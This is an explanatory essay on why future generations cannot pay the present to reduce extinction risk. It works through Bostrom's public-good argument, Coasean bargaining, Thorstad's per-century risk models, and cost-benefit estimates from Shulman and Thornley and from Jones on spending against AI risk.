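# Why Future Generations Cannot Pay Us to Prevent Human Extinction

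## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. Measures that make it less likely take money and effort now. Economists and philosophers have asked why societies spend so little on them. One answer is that most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot help pay for them.

Defence against asteroids is a simple case. An asteroid ten kilometres across would kill most or all people. One strikes the Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years, according to Parson's book review *The Big One* (2007), so the chance of a strike in the coming century is one or two in a million. Suppose the people alive today pay for telescopes and spacecraft that remove this risk. Most likely no such asteroid was coming, and they get nothing for their money. If one was coming, they save themselves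 and everyone who would live after them. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, thinks the number of people still to come could reach into the trillions (*The economics of human extinction*, Australian Treasury, 2026). If so, the 8 billion or so who pay are a small minority of those who gain.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Protection from the asteroid is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Since people are protected whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. The programme also creates an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the person causing it neither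 pays for nor is paid for. Asteroid defence benefits others, unlike factory smoke, the usual example of a harmful externality.

A person's willingness to pay for a benefit is the most she would give up to get it. Suppose that a programme costs the present generation (everyone alive now, whatever their age) $100 billion, and that the extra safety is worth, by this measure, $40 billion to them and $900 billion to everyone who will live later. The programme is worth far more than it costs, but it leaves the present generation $60 billion worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement, which is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers. If later people also paid present people $200 billion, the present generation would come out $140 billion ahead and later people $700 billion ahead, and the programme and payment together would be a Pareto improvement. More generally, if the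 programme costs C and is worth b to the living and B to later people, any payment larger than C − b and smaller than B leaves both groups better off. If b already exceeds C, the living have enough reason to act for their own sake, and the missing payment does not explain why they fail to.

The $900 billion is the contentious entry because many of those later people might never live without the programme. On the total view, additional good lives make an outcome better, so their lives are part of the gain. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and the usual form of this view does not count creating happy people as a gain in itself.

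### Bostrom's four claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument about payment in a few sentences of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). They contain four claims, which need to be treated separately because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. Safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good. A country that lowers the risk lowers it for every other country too.
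2. The good is also pan-generational: it reaches every later generation, and not only the next one or two.
3. Even a world state, a hypothetical single government acting for all living people, would capture only a small fraction of the benefit.
4. Future people might be willing to pay vast sums for this safety, and a trade would be good for both sides, but "obvious transaction difficulties" stand in the way.

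Many public goods outlast the people who pay for them. A sea wall may protect a town for a century, and when it crumbles, the people living there can build another. Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild, so every generation depends on all the earlier ones having survived. This dependence justifies the stronger word "pan-generational". The word does not imply that one generation can secure the good for ever, because people who survive this century's dangers give their successors only a chance to survive the next century's.

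The example of a world state separates the problem of countries free-riding on each other's efforts from the problem of collecting payment from future generations. A single government with the power to tax everyone alive would stop the free-riding, but it still could not tax the people of the year 2300. So the captured share, the part of a measure's total benefit that goes to those who pay for it, would stay low even under perfect international cooperation. How low depends on how long humanity lasts and on what counts as a benefit.

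The claim about a blocked trade is that an exchange would take place if something were not preventing it. A reader can accept everything Bostrom wrote about the spread of the benefits and still reject this claim, because if unborn people cannot be parties to a trade in any sense, there is no trade to block, even though most of the benefit still falls outside the present generation. The wording also matters in practice, because a difficulty in transacting sounds like something a clever enough institution might reduce.

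### The idea before and after 2013

Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) applied cost-benefit analysis, which compares costs and benefits in money, to asteroids, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Physicists had considered whether collisions in the accelerator might create a strange form of matter that converts everything it touches, and most thought it extremely unlikely. Posner put the cost of that outcome at $600 trillion and its probability at one in ten million a year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years of operation at a discount rate of 3 per cent, which turned the project's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. Parson thought the numbers were too easy to adjust to settle anything. If the probability is instead one in 500 million a year, the upper limit set by a team at the European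 laboratory CERN, the expected loss over the ten years falls to about $10 million and the project again has a net benefit.

The $600 trillion figure can include little value for future generations. Divided among the roughly 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, it comes to less than $100,000 each, while Posner counted $7 million for every American killed in a bioterrorist attack. This kind of calculation also treats society as a single payer that receives all the benefit, so it leaves out the question of who pays for whom. Parson came closer to that question. He wrote that asteroids pose only two difficulties, the technical one of choosing cheap and effective measures and the political one of paying for what is clearly a global public good. He thought the other dangers were less straightforward. Guarding against bioterrorism may require limits on research and civil liberties, and it is hard to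 say how much money would compensate people for those limits.

After Bostrom had added later generations to the idea, the philosopher Toby Ord called protection from existential risk an "intergenerational global public good" in *The Precipice* (2020). The term means that the benefits are spread across both the world and time. It does not imply that anyone is preventing a trade between generations.

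Leigh took up the missing payment directly when he gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. He writes M for the effort that goes into lowering the risk, and starts from a gap between two quantities, the marginal social benefit of that effort and the marginal private benefit:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

One more dollar spent on preventing extinction does more good in total than it does for whoever spends it, so people stop spending too soon. Part of this gap arises because future people bear the consequences of extinction risk but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate those who protect them. They also have no market in which to show how much they would be willing to pay.

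This list covers more than Bostrom's blocked trade. Bargaining and compensation are parts of a trade, while votes and lawsuits are remedies people can turn to when a trade fails. Villagers who cannot pay a smelter to stop emitting smoke may still elect a government that bans the smoke, or win an injunction against it. Future people cannot vote or sue in the present, so they lack these remedies too.

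Leigh names four other causes of the gap. Countries free-ride on one another; firms and states profit more from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards; nobody can estimate the probabilities well; and politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. All four would still operate, though less strongly, if every beneficiary were already alive. Full payment from future generations would therefore remove only one cause of neglect.

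In the Australian Treasury text, Leigh says the intergenerational externality arises only if one gives moral weight to future people, which he equates with taking the total view. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. An asteroid in 2150 would kill people who are unborn today but who would be alive by then in any case (leaving aside the ways a policy can change who comes to exist). Saving them is better for them, so a person-affecting view can count that benefit. That view usually leaves out the far larger group who would live only if the catastrophe did not happen.

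### What a bargain can do

Economists pay special attention to bargaining because of a result from Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) discusses an English lawsuit between neighbours whose houses were about the same height. In 1876 the owners of one house began rebuilding it with a much higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. After that, the man next door had smoke blown back down his chimneys whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges reversed the decision because he had lit the fires and so, in their view, had caused the smoke himself. Coase replied that both sides had caused the nuisance, since it took both the wall and the fires to produce it. If the two could bargain, each would have to take the smoke into account whatever the court decided.

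Suppose that clear chimneys are worth £40 to the man with the fires, and that keeping the timber on the roof is worth £25 to the builders. If the law allows the timber, he can offer them between £25 and £40 to take it down, and they will accept. If the law makes them pay for the smoke, they will take it down to avoid paying him £40. The timber goes either way, and the ruling decides only who bears the loss. Coase concluded more generally that when bargaining costs nothing, people will always rearrange their rights if this raises the total value of what they produce. Parties who can bargain freely will therefore deal with an externality without help if the harm exceeds the cost of ending it.

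Economists still argue about how to state this result and what "costless" must include. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. When bargaining has a cost, people bargain only if the gain is larger. In the chimney example, moving the timber brings a gain of £15, so if lawyers and meetings would cost £20, nobody negotiates and the court's ruling stands. The legal starting point then matters a great deal. For extinction, the starting point is that present people may run the risk, because unborn people cannot take them to court.

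Bostrom's phrase "transaction difficulties" seems to understate the problem. He supposes that future people would pay vast sums. Compared with a gain that large, even high expenses for lawyers, meetings and inspectors would hardly matter. If the trade still does not happen, it is probably because nobody can carry out some step of it at any price.

Coase also described ways to avoid expensive bargains. A landowner who controls a large tract, or a firm that buys up the affected properties, can decide between conflicting uses of the land without a contract. A single firm cannot handle smoke that reaches a vast number of people in different trades. Coase thought government regulation might do better in that case, though he warned that it has costs of its own and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. He described the government as a kind of "super-firm". Bostrom's world state is the largest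 super-firm that living people could form, and it would replace bargaining among countries with a decision. It still could not absorb future generations, the other party to this bargain, because they are not yet alive.

### What a trade with later generations would need

Coase wrote that anyone making an ordinary market transaction has to find someone to deal with, tell them they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that people keep to it. His parties were neighbours and businesses with money, so he could assume they were able to pay. We cannot assume this in a trade between generations. Adapted to this case, his steps give five conditions, all of which a trade must meet: the parties must be identifiable, each side must know what the other wants, the beneficiaries must have a means of payment, somebody must be able to enforce the promise, and the very many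 beneficiaries must agree among themselves.

A two-party example shows how easily living people can meet the conditions about identity and knowledge. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) describes a paper mill and a water treatment plant that want to use the same river in conflicting ways. Each owner knows who the other is, so they can negotiate. They need not know the best remedy when they start, because bargaining helps them find it. They may discover, for instance, that a new filter at the mill is the cheapest way to deal with the waste. Nobody can negotiate with the people of 2300, and it is doubtful whether people who may never exist can be parties to anything. Present people have to guess what those future people would want and how much they would give up for it, and the two sides cannot search together for a cheaper way to lower the risk.

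Later generations may be very rich, but a ship or a medicine that they make in 2300 is of no use to anyone in 2026. Their payment would have to increase the payers' real consumption while the payers are still alive. A promise to pay has a timing problem too, because the present generation must do its part first. By the time later generations could pay, they would already have the whole benefit, and nobody could take back a century of survival the way a bank repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying.

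Even if somebody solved all of these problems, the number of beneficiaries would still make bargaining difficult. Coase saw that bargaining becomes expensive when a nuisance affects a great many people, and here the beneficiaries include every future generation. Each generation would do best if the others paid, so generations would free-ride as Bostrom found countries do, and there would be no world state to collect the money they owed.

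## How the benefits are divided among countries and generations

Bostrom did not calculate how small a fraction of the benefit a world state would capture, but his paper contains most of the numbers for doing so. The simplest method is to count lives. Assume that extinction would cost every living person and every future person one life each, and that all these lives count equally. (The usual person-affecting view rejects this count from the start.)

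A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100 million, the reduction Bostrom uses in his example, would save an expected 80 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population, roughly the share of the United States, would account for 3.2 of those 80 lives. If it cares only about its own people, it will pay for the whole measure itself only when the benefit to all living people is more than 25 times the cost. A world state would count all 80 lives, so it would not have this reason to refuse.

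Bostrom thinks that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If so, the same measure saves 100 million future lives in expectation, and the 80 lives that the world state would count are less than one in a million of the total.

| Who pays | Expected lives saved among those who pay | Captured share, living people only | Captured share, all who might live |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.00000001 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
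| Country with 4% of world population | 3.2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 31 million |
| World state | 80 | all of it | 1 in 1.25 million |

Bostrom reached 10¹⁶ by following the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom assumed that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life. He counted lives of "normal duration" without saying how long that is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gets the same total by assuming that people live to 100. With lives of 75 years, there would be 1.3 × 10¹⁶ of them. A billion people is also an eighth of today's population, and keeping today's numbers throughout would give 8 × 10¹⁶ lives. Living people have already lived part of their lives, and if they have 40 years left on average, they stand to lose about one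 in 3 million of all the years at stake. Each of these changes reduces the world state's share by less than a factor of ten, and the assumption of a billion years matters far more.

### How many people are still to come

Some estimates are much larger than Bostrom's. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰, most of them digital minds in futures where humanity spreads to other stars and galaxies. Newberry argues that even someone extremely pessimistic about the chance of such futures should expect about 10²⁸. For comparison, he cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10²⁸ lives are still to come, a world state would capture roughly one part in 10¹⁸ of the benefits.

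Thorstad reports a wider range of estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who drew on Newberry. They multiplied the number of people a region could support by the time people might spend there. If Earth supports ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, the total is 10¹⁴ lives, and a world state's share of the benefits is one in 12,500. The same method gives 10²⁷ lives for the solar system and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way.

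Thorstad objects that this method estimates how many people would fit, whereas demographers estimate how many are likely to be born, which is far fewer. In a projection he cites, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears suppose that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, too few to replace each generation. The population then shrinks, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If so, the 8 billion alive today make up 21 to 29 per cent of everyone who stands to gain, and a world state would capture more than a fifth of the benefit rather than a tiny fraction.

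Thorstad doubts that groups with high birth rates will come to dominate the population and reverse the decline, or that technology will reverse it by making children easier to raise. Birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, children only partly adopt their parents' attitudes to family size, and fertility kept falling after washing machines and disposable nappies made parents' work easier. Over long periods, though, the projection depends on fertility staying below replacement. Geruso and Spears tried fertility rates from 1.0 to 1.8, all below replacement, and the total stayed at about 30 billion or less. If fertility returned to replacement and stayed there, births would continue for as long as humanity survived, and the total would depend on how long that was.

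The assumed length of survival is also the weak point in the figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must be no more than about two in a million in every century. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for the present century alone. So Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million, which looks tiny, would require an enormous improvement in safety that millions of later generations would have to maintain.

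### The split when every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, assessed the value of reducing existential risk using a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that accounts for later dangers. He revised the argument as *High risk, low reward* for the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He did not divide the gain between generations, but his formulas make it easy to do so.

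Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value v and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. The present century counts only if people get through it, which has probability 1 − r, so it contributes (1 − r)v. People reach the end of the next century only by surviving both, so it contributes (1 − r)²v. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the world:

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

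Now suppose that the living remove this century's risk and leave all later risks as they were. Each term in the sum loses one factor of 1 − r:

V′ = v[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v/r

The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v, the value of one century. The present century's contribution rises from (1 − r)v to v, so it receives rv of the gain, and later centuries receive the other (1 − r)v. The present century's share is therefore rv/v = r. Removing only half of the risk halves both gains and leaves the share the same.

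At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the world is worth 4v before the measure and 5v after it. The present century receives 0.2v, a fifth of the gain. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the value rises from 999v to 1,000v. The total gain is again v, but the present century receives only a thousandth of it. In both cases, part of the present century's gain goes to people born later in the century, so people alive today receive a share somewhat smaller than r.

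Thorstad pointed out that the total gain does not depend on r. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, because the survivors of a dangerous century face more dangerous centuries and can expect a short future. For the same reason, the more dangerous the world is and remains, the larger the share of the benefit that goes to the people who pay for safety.

In a world that stays dangerous, the division among countries can matter more than the division among generations. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the country with 4 per cent of the population captures at most 4 per cent of 20 per cent, or 0.8 per cent, of the whole benefit. Joining a world state would multiply its share by 25, while full payment from later centuries, with nothing from other countries, would multiply it by only five. For this country, the missing payment from the future is the larger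 obstacle only if the present century's share of the benefit is below 4 per cent.

The calculations so far assume that every century has the same value, but later ones might be worth much more. If the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v and so on, then removing this century's risk gains v/r, and the present century's share of the gain falls from r to r². At a risk of 20 per cent, that share is 4 per cent. Thorstad also considers value that grows with the square or the cube of the number of centuries. Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. At the same risk, the present century's share is about 0.4 per cent with the square and 0.03 per cent with the cube. The share can therefore be small even when the risk is high, if value grows quickly enough. Thorstad urges caution about such growth, since demographers expect the population to shrink,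 and since an expansion that starts late adds little when people will probably not survive to begin it.

### Whether later centuries will be safer

Many people who think the present is dangerous expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to control that power. If it survives this period, its risk falls to a low level and stays there.

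In the simplest version, the risk is r in this century and q in every later one. If people survive this century, this century and all later ones are worth v[1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …], which equals v/q. They survive with probability 1 − r, so the world is worth (1 − r)v/q. Removing this century's risk raises that to v/q, a gain of rv/q. The present century's part of that gain is rv, as before, so its share is rv divided by rv/q, which is q.

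The present century's share of the benefit does not depend on how high the risk is now. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century, removing the present risk gains 200v, of which 0.2v, or one part in a thousand, falls in the present century. For the share to be as low as one in a million, the later risk must also be about one in a million per century. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the later risk must be one in ten million per century. Bostrom's example also assumes that the population falls from 8 billion to 1 billion, so the present share is then about eight in ten million, the same figure as in the first table.

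The period of danger may last longer than a century. If it lasts N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain from removing this century's risk becomes

v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

In this formula, v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and the rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe ones. With a risk of 20 per cent during the danger and 0.1 per cent afterwards, it gives these results:

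| Length of the dangerous period | Total gain | Present century's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 200v | 0.1% |
| 2 centuries | 160v | 0.12% |
| 5 centuries | 83v | 0.24% |
| 10 centuries | 28v | 0.7% |
| 20 centuries | 3.9v | 5% |
| 50 centuries | 1.0v | 20% |

If safety comes only after 50 dangerous centuries, the promise of it makes almost no difference, because civilisation is very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does about today's danger, so she is better off spending her money on enjoying the time she has.

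Thorstad thinks the arguments for a short period of danger are weak. People usually say that risk is high now because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning risk ought to rise. We should expect risk to fall only if we have a reason to think people will get much better at managing technology.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the claim that risk will fall sharply, and he considers two kinds of wisdom, unity and patience. Greater unity would lead governments to care about all of humanity. But a government that serves 5 per cent of the world's people would then have only 20 times as many to protect, and he thinks the increase needed is orders of magnitude larger. Greater patience would also help, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

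In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, people work either to produce things to consume or to make the world safer. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety work. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers into safety work. Under certain conditions, the best allocation of labour drives risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the largest dangers come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it.

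Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, and Thorstad points out that they tend to spend too little on global public goods. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument. If every generation neglects safety because it captures only a tiny share of the benefit, later centuries will be dangerous, and the share will not be so tiny because the expected future will be shorter. The share can be one in a million only if later generations protect themselves extremely well, even though their descendants cannot pay them either. They might do so if safety becomes cheap or if they want it enough for their own sake, but Bostrom's argument about incentives gives no reason to expect it.

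Settling other planets might also get humanity out of danger. It would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Most of his total comes from human activity, including engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Thorstad thinks that people able to release a disease that kills everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars. Colonies around distant stars would have years to prepare, but it will take many millennia to establish them, and by then the dangerous period would have lasted too long to keep the present generation's share of the benefits small.

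In 2013, Bostrom gave reasons for optimism that answer some of these doubts. He thought risk might be extremely low once humanity reaches "technological maturity", when productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels possible. Few dangerous technologies would then be left to discover, so progress would eventually stop adding new dangers, contrary to Thorstad's suggestion that risk should keep rising with technology. Bostrom also expected a mature civilisation to have independent space colonies and to use superintelligent advice to foresee threats. But these reasons apply to the period after maturity and do not show how many dangerous centuries come before it. One argument that the wait could be short is that artificial intelligence might soon put civilisation under a single body able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside, saying the questions it raises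 are too difficult for one paper.

A better reply is that even a modest chance of a safe future makes the present century's expected share small. If there is a 10 per cent chance that risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it never falls, then removing this century's risk gains 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or 20.9v. The present century receives 0.2v of this, slightly less than 1 per cent. If the safe level is one in a million, the share falls to one in 100,000. Thorstad's objections would have to show that a safe future is very improbable, not just doubtful, to bring the expected share back up to 20 per cent. This reply will not persuade people who refuse to let an unlikely but enormous payoff dominate a decision. Philosophers call such dominance fanaticism, and Thorstad mentions the worry when he discusses the chance of infinite value.

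### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out that this kind of argument relies on the population recovering after the smaller war. If it never recovers, the smaller war also reduces the size of every later generation.

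A catastrophe's "long-term value ratio" is the percentage of all present and future lives it takes, divided by the percentage of present lives it takes. Extinction takes 100 per cent of both, so its ratio is 1. A disaster followed by a quick and full recovery has a ratio close to zero. The share of the benefit that a world state captures by preventing a catastrophe equals its share for extinction divided by the catastrophe's ratio. If a war has a ratio of 1, preventing it benefits later people in the same proportion as preventing extinction does. If the ratio is 0.01, the living capture a hundred times as large a share as they do from preventing extinction.

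The ratio depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so people become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old size. If families instead follow social norms about how many children to have, the population has no tendency to recover. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

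Alexandrie and Eden also use the Barro-Becker model, in which parents care about both their own consumption and their children. When many workers die, wages rise. Higher incomes let people afford more children, but each hour of childcare means more lost pay, which is a reason to have fewer. With standard parameter values, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 per cent. Larger losses get worse over time, and the ratio is highest for a disaster that kills about 35 per cent of people. A world state would capture an even smaller share of the benefits from preventing that disaster than from preventing extinction.

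These results apply to disasters that kill people but destroy nothing else, as a pandemic might. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all machines and buildings would leave each survivor with as much equipment as before. Wages would not change, so economic models of fertility predict that people would have no more or fewer children than before, and that the population would stay 50 per cent smaller permanently. The ratio is again 1. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving lives with malaria nets, and investing enough to keep capital per person constant, could add about 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as Greaves and MacAskill estimated for biosecurity. They warn against taking such figures literally, and the estimate holds only if the Barro-Becker model remains true indefinitely.

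That condition is hard to believe over a billion years. If land or energy limited the population at any later time, the effect of an early disaster would disappear. Alexandrie and Eden accept that this could happen, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because artificial intelligence leads to growth that reaches physical limits. They consider their challenge most pressing if fertility stays low or if extinction is likely for other reasons. In both cases the future contains relatively few people, and people alive today receive a fairly large share of the benefits. In a vast future where resources limit the population, people alive today receive only a tiny share, and the population recovers from smaller disasters but not from extinction.

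Bostrom's third claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. If future lives count as benefits, a world state that served only the living would miss most of the value of preventing extinction, even at a constant risk of 20 per cent per century or with only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. It would capture half only if later centuries each carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction or the population collapsed faster than Geruso and Spears project. For its share to be as small as one in a thousand or one in a million, there would have to be a real chance that later centuries will be very safe or worth far more than this one.

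## What living people would pay for their own safety

A small share of a benefit can be worth more than the full cost of providing it. In Bostrom's example, a world state captures less than a millionth of the benefit. But if each of the 80 lives it would count is worth $7 million, its share is worth $560 million. At a price of $300 million, the measure would be worth buying for living people even if they cared nothing for anyone born later.

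The $7 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people would pay $700 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, the value is $7 million. Economists estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and American agencies use it to judge rules on traffic and pollution. Because it reflects what people pay for their own safety, it is a reasonable guide to what living people would pay if they ignored later generations.

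### The case for a $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's figures for the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent from artificial intelligence, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying if such a catastrophe happens is at least five in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

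They propose a programme of prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, stronger arms treaties and research on AI safety. They put its cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves an expected 181,500 lives.
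2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 per cent a year, as if the whole cost came today and the whole benefit in ten years, reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their part is worth about $517 billion.

So living Americans gain more than the programme costs, even if they ignore foreigners and everyone not yet born. If these numbers are right, future generations' inability to pay cannot explain why the government has not funded the programme.

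The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds like ours, which differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it.

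The programme could still be worth its cost if some of these estimates are wrong. On the cautious assumptions above, its benefits to living Americans cover its cost if it cuts the risk by 0.077 percentage points, about 4 per cent of the assumed total. With the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a cut of 0.031 points would be enough. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, and with these more generous assumptions they find benefits more than 20 times the cost. But if the decade's risk were 0.2 per cent instead of 1.85 per cent, the programme would have to remove nearly 40 per cent of it to cover its cost on the cautious assumptions.

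A very cheap item in the package could be making an expensive one look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley list items costing about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion goes on biological defences. Ord's 3 per cent risk from engineered pandemics is about 0.3 per cent a decade, so these defences would have to remove a third of it to achieve the 0.1-point reduction alone. (The fraction needed is lower in practice, because Ord's figure leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but still let humanity recover.) Artificial intelligence gets $10 billion, and removing a tenth of Ord's risk from that source would achieve the whole reduction.

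A separate argument for the biological spending rests on firmer evidence. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1 per cent. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological items cost. This argument doesn't depend on predicting an unprecedented disaster, but it also doesn't show that the spending would do much to prevent extinction.

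### Jones's model of selfish spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what level of spending would be best, rather than whether one programme is worth funding. He starts by multiplying the value of a life by the risk of death. At $10 million a life, an American would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). He also points to the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although he admits there is little reason to think that amount was optimal.

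In his model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. Extinction happens at the end of the period with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't happen, the person goes on to a remaining life worth V, which a factor β discounts to the present. She chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u measures the wellbeing she gets from consumption. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety costs as much wellbeing as it brings:

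u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the wellbeing she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then s/(1 − s) is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. He suggests 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 for these, which makes s/(1 − s) equal to 1.8 per cent.

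To get more exact answers, Jones assumes that each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction of whatever removable risk is left:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part that money can remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how well the money works. The condition for the best spending, his equation (6), becomes

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀βV/u′(c)

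In his baseline, the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and people spend on safety for ten years before the danger comes. Spending one year's output would remove half of the removable risk. His values, with income set to 1, give e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)², so x = 0.158. People who care only about themselves should apparently spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. That removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 per cent.

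Jones then adds modest altruism by assuming that people also value a future population as large as today's, and that each life in it is worth twice the remaining life of an average living American. This raises the best spending level to 29.5 per cent of GDP. He also ran 10 million simulations with selfish people, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other inputs widely. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. (Leigh, in the Australian Treasury text, cites this average as the baseline result.) In 33.1 per cent of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

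The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the paper's main conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no value. It places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade.

### What a cut in risk costs

The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with its inputs. In Jones's slides of August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per American. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than the average dollar does, but even they buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety each. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and provide safety worth about $33,000.

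The problem seems to be in equation (6). Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If the equation includes all ten years of cost, the right side falls from 4.23 to 0.42. The left side can't be less than 1, so the best selfish spending in the baseline is zero. With modest altruism it is about 5 per cent rather than 29.5 per cent. Most of the simulation runs with selfish people would also give zero.

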